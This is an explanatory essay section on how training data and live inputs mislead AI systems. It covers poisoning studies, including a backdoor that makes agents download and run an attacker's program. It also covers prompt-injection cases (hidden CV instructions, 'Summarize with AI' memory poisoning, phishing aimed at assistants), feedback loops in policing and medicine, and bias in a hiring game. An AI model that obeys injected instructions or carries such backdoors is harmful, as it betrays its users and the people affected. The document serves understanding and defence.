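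Adding training text does not work for every purpose. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false documents about hazardous biology into their training data, hoping to obscure the facts. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on such documents often raised their scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

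Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider a model's later behaviour, as well as its abilities, when choosing pretraining data. Their models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they increased the share of artificial documents in the training data. The experiment shows that text about AI can shape a model's behaviour, but not how much the stories and news reports already on the web have affected the chatbots people use.

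## Data planted by outsiders in training sets and live inputs

Researchers supplied the insecure code and bad advice in the fine-tuning experiments. Outsiders can also feed text to a model, because developers collect training text from websites that anyone can write on, and chatbots read web pages, emails and uploaded files while in use.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from its conversations. Within a day users had it posting racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline, blaming a coordinated attack by a small group. Some of the messages did not depend on learning, because Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to repeat.

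Newer systems are vulnerable to planted data both in training and in use. Data poisoning means deliberately placing harmful examples in a model's future training data. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a system reads while in use. Suppose someone wants to corrupt a chatbot that drafts a hospital's discharge letters. They could post false drug doses across the web, which might influence the model's next version at every hospital that uses it until the developer trains a new one. They could also hide an instruction in a referral letter, which could take effect the same day but could influence only the system that reads the letter.

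### 250 documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much poisoned text an attacker needs. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A successfully poisoned model wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise wrote normally, so a test without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor.

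A hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor at any of the four model sizes. With 250, it worked at all four, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more text, so on that assumption the attacker's work grows with the model. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives these figures:

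| Model | Training tokens | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | Share filled by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays near 250 as the training set grows, adding clean text does not weaken the attack. A larger training set also draws on more sources that outsiders can add text to.

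The loss formula for next-word prediction may explain this. If a trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, gibberish follows it every time, and none of the clean text contradicts the pattern, however much of it the corpus holds. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution. They found the same result in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made little difference.

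The study does not show that 250 documents could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether an attacker could get them there. Anthropic argues that getting text into a particular training set was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed, and was their main one.

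### From a web comment to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how large that obstacle is for text in web comments. They inserted test comments into saved copies of web pages, leaving live sites alone, and ran the pages through the filters of an open training corpus. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for format, language and quality:

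3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

That is a small chance per page, but 0.13% of a web crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same corpus (0.067%). At this rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. Text in automated advertisements did not get into the corpus because it was missing from the text extracted from the pages. The estimate for comments may be too high because some sites have spam protection that is not visible in a saved page. Other developers' filters may also give different results.

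The risk is probably greater for people who use less common languages. Ten thousand planted pages would make up 0.001% of a billion pages in one language but 1% of a million pages in another.

### What survives later training

Training sets usually include accurate pages about vaccines, so a false vaccine claim should be harder to plant than a rare trigger phrase, which no other pages contradict. Even so, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* that replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to produce harmful medical text. In one test, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing a million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 generated articles, which cost $5 in total, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical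 benchmarks, so a hospital comparing those scores would not have detected the poisoning.

These models had 1.3 or 4 billion parameters, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. The researchers judged them by their completions of short phrases about medical subjects, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a finished chatbot.

The share of bad text matters more when the damage is general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a share *ε* of its training tokens is corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts, is roughly

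Δ(*ε*) ≈ *Cε^a*

where *C* and *a* vary with the model and the stage of training. If *a* were 0.5, for example, cutting the corrupt share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth.

Two experiments from 2026 gave conflicting evidence on whether clean post-training removes planted behaviour. In one, Graf and colleagues taught models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, preference for the chosen company rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest models. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of this increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

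In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of models' pretraining tokens, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a type of ordinary-looking file path, and the planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's program. Larger models kept more of the planted behaviour. When given 32 tries at each test request containing the trigger, the agent with 4 billion parameters issued the harmful command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. The 92.7% figure implies an average rate of at least 8% per try. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their ordinary test scores matched those of clean models.

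A plausible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning can shift a general preference but contains nothing that corrects the response to a specific trigger. The experiments also used different models and training methods, and neither used a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

Hu's results also suggest that 250 poisoned documents are too few to produce more complex behaviour. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in material the agent read, the largest agent issued the command for 10.5% of requests. In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that produced gibberish, the rate was 1.4%.

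### Commands and data in one stream

Prompt injection resembles an older problem in ordinary software. When a clerk types a surname into a hospital's search form, the software may paste it into a database command. Someone could then enter text that changes the command. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database treats the surname only as a value to look up.

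A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a retrieved web page as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train a model to give priority to some parts of the sequence, or mark which parts are data. But *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes these methods as attempts to impose a distinction on technology that lacks it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the agency's warning that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

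Prompt injection can be unfair as well as unsafe. The Record gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for the screening software to approve it. If that works, an honest applicant may lose the interview.

By 2026, attackers were trying prompt injection outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another company, Barracuda, found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

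A hidden instruction can outlast a conversation if it enters the notes that many assistants keep about a user. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described companies that had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicked the button, the instructions were meant to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These counts cover attempts and do not measure how often an assistant's advice changed. Researchers have succeeded in attacking agents, though. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

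The medical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says injection is often more pressing than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents. That seems right for most hospitals, because an attacker needs only one document that the system will read and doesn't have to wait for a developer to train a new model.

### Russian propaganda or a lack of good sources?

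It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot repeats propaganda because someone manipulated it or because it found no better sources. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives about a third of the time.

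NewsGuard believes the network does this on purpose. The American Sunlight Project had already warned that the sites seemed aimed more at chatbots than at people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call the tactic "LLM grooming".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, blame gaps in the available information instead. Working from Manchester and Bern, they tried 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. One of NewsGuard's own questions, about whether Volodymyr Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, produced no references to Pravda sites, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. The chatbots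 were more likely to use pro-Kremlin material on questions with little coverage elsewhere.

The two sets of figures could both be right. For example, if chatbots repeated propaganda in 2% of answers to well-covered questions and 40% of answers to obscure ones, a test with 10% obscure questions would give a rate of about 6%, and one with 80% would give about 32%. Riddle Russia also thinks the findings are compatible, but notes that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method, while the academics have.

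The two sides are partly answering different questions. The scale of the network is some evidence that its owners want to influence chatbots, but it does not show that they succeed. The academic study is better evidence about when the sites turn up in answers, though it used only 13 prompts. A network that publishes millions of articles can also make its success more likely by covering subjects that nobody else does. Lawfare describes chatbots picking up some falsehoods by accident and others through deliberate seeding.

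It is also unclear how much of this involves training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its title but quotes a NewsGuard passage that refers to "retrieved data". A link to a Pravda site in an answer suggests live retrieval, while a false claim without a link could come from training or retrieval. Blocking the network's sites in search would help with retrieval, but it would not change what a model had already learned or supply good sources on obscure subjects.

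### Provenance, filters and checks on answers

A provenance record shows where each training document came from, when the developer collected it and who could have edited it. Sackley argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that developers have worked on downstream measures, such as bias audits, and largely ignored how the data is supplied.

With such records, a developer could remove comments, give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare copies of a page from different dates to find sudden additions. Graf and colleagues proposed all three but did not test them. Only 3.4% of the pages in their sample had comments, so removing comments would affect few pages, but it would also delete a lot of harmless discussion. After someone discovers an attack, the developer can also use the records to look for other documents from the same source.

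Even a known source can be unsafe. The supplement to the medical study classifies Wikipedia as "stable" because its editors police it, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in a training set.

A filter has to catch nearly every planted document when an attack needs only a small number of them. If an attacker plants 250 documents and a filter catches 90%, 25 remain, fewer than the 100 that were too few in Souly's experiment. But an attacker who planted 2,500 would still get 250 through. Filters built to catch accidentally harmful text may also miss planted documents, because those in Hu's most successful attack read like ordinary technical writing.

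Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims.

Another option is to check the model's answers. Alber and colleagues compared the medical statements in a model's output with a database of accepted medical relationships, and caught 91.9% of harmful content. Their F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that are correct, implies that about one in five warnings was a false alarm. The method needs a reliable database, and many subjects outside medicine don't have one.

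### Limiting what a system can do

Detecting hidden instructions helps but is not enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If a detector has an independent 95% chance of stopping each malicious email, an attacker who sends 100 has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one through. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to limit the damage from a successful attack by controlling which internal systems an AI component can reach and what actions it can trigger, according to SecurityBrief UK.

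For example, the hospital could let its chatbot read referral letters and draft replies, but not send emails or change prescriptions. A hidden instruction could then spoil a draft, but it could not make the chatbot send an email or change a prescription. Limits on actions also help against poisoned training data, since a backdoored agent still has to issue a harmful command to do damage. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments, giving them as few permissions as possible and asking a person to confirm risky operations.

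These limits make a system less useful, but the loss can be modest. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a design called CaMeL, in which one model plans the task using only the user's request. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot take actions, and ordinary software checks where each piece of information came from before allowing a step. The system completed 77% of tasks in a standard test for agents with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The guarantees cover only actions, so they would not stop a false statement in a referral letter from reaching the summary a doctor reads.

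## Decisions that determine which outcomes are recorded

Accurate data that nobody has tampered with can still mislead a model, because an organisation's decisions affect which outcomes it records. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it gives them a loan. Police officers come across crimes in the places where they patrol. When nurses act on an alert, the hospital never learns what would have happened to the patient if they had ignored it.

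### The loans nobody made

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender, and 2,000 of them have no credit history. In both groups, 90% would repay, but the lender believes that only 60% of those without a history would, so it refuses them all. It lends to the other 8,000, and 7,200 repay. Of the 2,000 people it refused, 1,800 would also have repaid, but the lender has no record of this because it never lent to them.

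This is the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is recorded only if someone made a particular decision. It makes mistaken rejections much harder to notice than mistaken approvals. If the lender had been too optimistic about people without a credit history, it would have seen many defaults and changed its mind. Because it rejected them, it has no repayment records that could show it was too pessimistic. A model trained on the 8,000 loans has no outcomes to learn from for the other applicants, and a test on held-back loans covers only people the lender approved.

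The bias can also make a group look less risky than it is. Suppose loan officers interview applicants with no credit history and approve only the few who impress them, and 95% of those few repay. If nobody records the officers' impressions, the training data show only that borrowers without a history repaid 95% of the time. A model trained on these data may then recommend lending to all applicants without a history, including those the officers had good reason to turn down.

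### Testing a model on people the lender refused

One way around the problem is to compare decision-makers who differ in strictness. Suppose a lender assigns applications to its officers at random. A strict officer approves 600 of 1,000, and 552 of those borrowers repay. A lenient officer approves 800 of 1,000, and 704 repay. If both rank applicants in the same order, the lenient officer's extra 200 loans went to people the strict officer would have refused, and 152 of them (76%) repaid. The comparison gives no repayment rate for the 200 applicants whom both officers would refuse.

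Another way is to give more weight to borrowers who resemble the people the lender usually refuses. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine this with the importance weighting used for covariate shift, so that a lender could estimate how a model will do in a new town before using it there. If *D* is 1 for applicants who got a loan and 0 for the rest, and π(*x*) is the share of applicants with record *x* who got one, the estimated error is the average over all past applicants of

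[ *P*_new(*x*) / *P*_past(*x*) ] × [ *D* / π(*x*) ] × loss

Suppose half of 1,000 past applicants had a steady income and half an irregular one. The lender approved 400 applicants with steady incomes and 100 with irregular incomes, and a model makes errors on 10% of the steady-income borrowers and 30% of the irregular-income borrowers. Its error rate among all borrowers is 70 out of 500, or 14%. In the new town, 80% of applicants have irregular incomes. Each past borrower with an irregular income gets a weight of (0.8/0.5) × (1/0.2) = 8, and each one with a steady income gets (0.2/0.5) × (1/0.8) = 0.5. The estimated error rate for applicants in the new town is (40 × 0.5 + 30 × 8)/1,000 = 26%, nearly twice the 14% measured among past borrowers.

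Ulichney and Coston's full method also trains a model to predict the loss from an applicant's record, then uses the weighted cases to correct that model's mistakes. In experiments with intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that dealt with only one of the two problems.

Weighting the loan records depends on four assumptions. First, among people with the same record, the decision to lend must be unrelated to whether they would repay, which fails if loan officers act on unrecorded impressions. Second, the same record must carry the same risk in both towns. Third, every kind of applicant must have had some chance of a loan. Fourth, the new town must not be full of people of a kind who rarely applied before. The available data are not enough to test the first two assumptions. The third fails for the lender that refused everyone without a credit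 history, because π(*x*) is zero for those applicants and there are no loans to them that could be weighted.

### Two areas and one officer

A lender that refuses applicants does not learn whether they would have repaid. Police forces that use software to direct patrols face a further problem, because each patrol adds records from the place it visits. Those records can lead the software to send more patrols there, creating a feedback loop.

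*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing as drawing balls from an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and each recorded incident is a ball in the colour of the area where it happened. Every morning the software draws a ball at random and the officer goes to the matching area. The software then puts the ball back and, if the officer saw a crime there, adds another of the same colour.

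Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but past records show 60 incidents in A and 40 in B. The next recorded incident has a 60% chance of coming from A, which would make A's share 61/101, and a 40% chance of coming from B, which would make it 60/101. The expected share is

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 60%

The same calculation applies to every later incident, so the expected share stays at 60%. The officer could record ten thousand crimes and still have no evidence that the two areas are alike. Sending the officer to a random area each day would reveal the similarity fairly soon.

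In any one city, the share will drift from 60% at first and then settle at a value that follows a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting counts. With 60 and 40 incidents, the share will usually settle between about 50% and 69%. With only 6 and 4, it could plausibly settle anywhere from 30% to 86%, so a few chance events in the first weeks can determine where patrols go for years.

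If an officer has a 10% chance of seeing a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B, the share of patrols going to B eventually reaches 100%, whatever the starting counts. A fair allocation would send about 52% of patrols there. The share keeps growing because a visit to B is slightly more likely than a visit to A to add a recorded crime, and each crime recorded in B makes the next visit to B more likely.

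The drift can be slow. If each area starts with 50 incidents and the software never discards old records, B's share reaches only about 61% on average after 13,000 recorded incidents. The drift is faster when the crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records, as real products do. The proof establishes the long-run outcome, but a police force might replace its software long before then.

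Their correction discards some records. When an officer finds a crime in one area, the software keeps the record with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to the other area. Suppose 90% of 1,000 visits go to A and the rest go to B, and officers see a crime on 10% of visits to either area. They find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. Weighting every record by one divided by the patrol rate would also correct the imbalance, and is essentially the same method as the correction for refused applicants. It has the same weakness, because an area that officers never visit has no records to keep or weight.

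### Oakland

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol, then a leading crime-forecasting product, in Oakland, California. They ran its published algorithm on police records of drug crime and compared the forecasts with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was widespread across the city, but police records were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, which *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes as predominantly Black. If police had followed the forecasts, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac added extra incidents wherever the software sent officers, it predicted an even higher likelihood of crime in the same places.

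Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data to test their urn model. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and the next had 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols split between the two. When the model counted only crimes that officers discovered, it moved towards sending all the patrols to the first area. With the correction, it approached the right share. They then ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol itself. Its allocations varied greatly from run to run. Filtering the records brought them close to the correct ratio, though they remained noisy.

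The most serious objection to both simulations is that drug crime is close to a worst case, because officers discover most drug offences themselves. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, the crimes that police mainly used PredPol to forecast, whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered incidents count equally and both reflect the true rates, Ensign's formula puts the busiest area's share at about 60% instead of 56.7%, an error but not a runaway feedback loop. In Ensign's PredPol simulation, however, the loop persisted even with many reports. People in some neighbourhoods are also less willing to call the police, and the correction may no longer work when reporting is skewed. A health survey measures drug use but not street dealing.

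There is less evidence from real use, and it is inconclusive. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler reported results from a randomised trial in Los Angeles. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers followed the software's forecasts and days when they followed human analysts' forecasts. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. The trial also compared the software with analysts who used the same kind of police records, so it could not detect a bias common to both.

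Reporters at Gizmodo and The Markup obtained millions of PredPol's crime forecasts for dozens of US police forces and published an analysis in 2021. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites it as showing that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A feedback loop could have produced this pattern, but so could a model that copied skewed records once. For the 11 forces that supplied arrest data, the reporters found that arrest rates in the forecast areas were much the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. If patrols were generating many extra arrests, the rates should have been higher on days with a forecast.

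A second analysis by The Markup, in 2023, examined 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to police. The mathematics of the feedback loop is sound and the unequal targeting is well documented, but nobody has shown in a working police force that patrols directed by the software made the targeting worse over time.

### When retraining settles down

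The urn is an example of a more general situation in which the data depends on the model an organisation is using. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical theory of this situation. In it, *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters *θ*. Ordinary training assumes that this distribution is fixed, but here using a retrained model changes the distribution, so the model may need retraining again.

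Suppose a shop stocks its shelves according to a sales forecast and sells more when they are fuller, so that average sales are 10 plus half the current forecast. The shop starts with a forecast of 0 and sells 10. It retrains its model on that figure and forecasts 10, so it sells 15. It then forecasts 15 and sells 17.5. The forecasts approach 20, and a forecast of 20 produces average sales of 20. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that forecasts 20 in this case performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model back.

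Other shops might never get there.

| Average outcome | Successive predictions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5 × prediction | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … | Settles at 20 |
| 10 + 1.2 × prediction | 0, 10, 22, 36.4 … | Grows without limit |
| 10 − prediction | 0, 10, 0, 10 … | Alternates for ever |

The main theorem says when retraining is certain to settle. Let *ε* measure how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Let *β* be a limit on how abruptly the slope of the loss function can change, and *γ* a minimum for how strongly the loss curves upwards. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so retraining converges if

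*ε* < *γ*/*β*

With squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the condition becomes *ε* < 1. The first shop has *ε* = 0.5, and its distance from 20 halves with each retraining. Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples showing that retraining may never settle if any one of the conditions fails.

Later papers relaxed the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves a similar result for models whose loss is not strongly convex in the parameters, provided that it is strongly convex in the predictions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a wider class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the alternating case, for example, if the shop trains on its last two rounds together, its forecasts go 0, 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25, 5.6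 and approach 5.

These guarantees are hard to use because an organisation rarely knows *ε*. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which would not be true of a hospital during an epidemic.

A stable model can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining settles on the model with the largest possible loss on the data it produces. Minimizing that loss may also be a bad goal, because a model can lower its loss by causing more of the harm it predicts. Suppose 70% of a bank's risky-looking customers would default anyway, and the bank charges higher interest to people it expects to default. For every 10 points its prediction is above 50%, the extra interest adds 2 points to the default rate. Retraining settles at a prediction of 75%, which is correct, since 75% then default. But a prediction of 83% gives a lower average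 squared error, even though it overstates the risk, because it pushes the true default rate up to about 77% and so makes the outcomes easier to predict.

### An alert that prevents what it predicts

A hospital's predictive model may look less accurate when it helps staff prevent the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 100 patients on a ward each year show certain warning signs, and 40 of them deteriorate if nobody acts. The hospital introduces an alert for every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%. Nurses respond quickly, and only 10 of the 100 deteriorate.

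If the hospital retrains the model on that year's records, patients with these signs appear to have a 10% risk of deteriorating. That is below the limit, so the new model gives no alert, and 40 patients deteriorate again the following year. Retraining on that year's records restores the alert. The alert therefore switches on and off from year to year, much as the shop's forecasts alternate between 0 and 10, but at the hospital 30 patients come to avoidable harm every second year.

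*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how successful treatment makes the model that prompted it look less accurate. In its example, doctors respond to a septic shock alert by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. The patient's blood pressure never falls, so the alert appears to have overestimated the risk, and staff may stop trusting it.

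In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how acting on a model's predictions affects models trained afterward. In one scenario, doctors acted on a model's predictions of death and saved some patients, and the researchers then retrained the model once on the altered records. When set to still catch 90% of deaths, the retrained model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors that a model correctly leaves unflagged. In another scenario, doctors in the same hospital were already acting on a different model's predictions of kidney injury, and a newly trained model for death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. The size of these losses depends on how often the simulated doctors followed the predictions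 and how well their treatment worked, both of which the researchers had to assume.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Predictions can also come true because doctors act on them. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model for ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital reserves ECMO for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After being retrained on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. ECMO may have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital has no data that would show this because it no longer gives them the treatment.

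A prediction can block learning in this way even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some predictions change only how an outcome comes about. For example, a patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment might have died even with treatment. The death seems to confirm the prediction, but it would have seemed to do so even if the prediction had been wrong.

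van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that the usual checks can miss this kind of harm. Their main example concerns radiotherapy for people with advanced cancer. A hospital that has been treating everyone decides to spare some patients the side effects, and treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. These are the people with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

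In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the second group, and only 25 of them survive that long. The 25 additional deaths widen the gap in survival between the two groups, which raises the model's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.73. A hospital that monitored AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

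Whether a higher AUROC is good news depends on what the hospital did before and whom it treats now:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | All | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | None | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | All | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | None | Harm | Benefit |

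The deterioration alert belongs in the last row, so a fall in its AUROC would suggest that it is saving people. The table strictly applies only when the model divides patients into two groups, the mix of patients stays the same, and the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. Real wards don't meet these conditions exactly, but the table is still enough to refute the common assumption that a model with steady or rising accuracy is safe to leave in place.

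The paper also shows that if a model's predicted risks are calibrated both before and after people act on them, then acting on them changed nothing, and the model was no use for deciding on treatment.

Hospitals therefore need to know what would have happened without the model. Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use a model or not, and compare how patients fare. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the end. A second option is a model that predicts each patient's risk under a stated treatment, for example "40% if nobody acts, 10% with fluids now". Retraining such a model does not make the warning signs look harmless, but this approach requires either trial data or records of everything that influenced doctors' choices. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes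 that earlier predictions influenced. That would help only if the hospital recorded which outcomes were influenced, and it leaves less data to learn from.

### Tufas as doctors, Wekis as janitors

In all these cases, the loop depends on retraining the model. Language models can also learn from outcomes within a single conversation, with no change to their parameters. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such learning could create prejudice against made-up groups.

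The researchers, at Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted a game that psychologists had used with human players. The model acts as a hiring consultant in a fictional city with four groups of people, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it fills one job by choosing among four applicants, one from each group. It is told immediately whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if so. The researchers do not tell the model that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

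The 20 jobs fall into four types, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rate high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers and childcare aides each rate high on one. To measure segregation, the researchers took each group's spread over the four types and calculated

2 − average entropy

in which entropy, in bits, is 2 for a group spread evenly over all four types and 0 for a group confined to one. A score of 0 therefore means no segregation, and 2 means that each group has a single type of job. A group split equally between two types would score 1.

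| Who did the hiring | Segregation score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answered | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

(Random choice scores above 0 because 40 hires never divide up perfectly evenly.)

When a model hires a Tufa as a doctor, the hire will probably succeed, and the model then tends to choose Tufas for similar jobs. It therefore rarely gets evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. The jobs each group ended up in mostly differed from run to run, as they did with human players, so the pattern generally came from early results in the game rather than from associations with the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. When it answered directly, its allocations varied much less between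 runs, so the names or the order of the applicants may have played some part.

Newer and larger models segregated more than older ones from the same family. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. The models that did best on BBQ, a standard test for social bias that asks isolated questions, tended to do worst in the game. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and it is unclear whether the trend has continued in later models.

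Neither random variation in the model's answers nor asking it to reason first solved the problem. Segregation also appeared when the models placed refugees in Canadian cities or conscripts in military camps, with average scores of 1.13 and 1.26. The models relied less on group membership when they had relevant facts about individuals. Telling them each refugee's age and education lowered the score by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.42 for hair colour and tattoo shape.

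Because nine hires in ten succeed in the game, a player who settles early on a hiring pattern has little reason to try another. Segregating the groups also loses no points, because every applicant is equally good. In a version where the chance of success varied between jobs from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o scored 0.82 when it answered directly and 0.60 when it reasoned first, less than in the original game but well above random choice. Real employers may also wait months to learn how a hire turned out, and they know more about applicants than the name of their group. The experiment shows that models can form such biases from outcomes alone, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in real recruitment.

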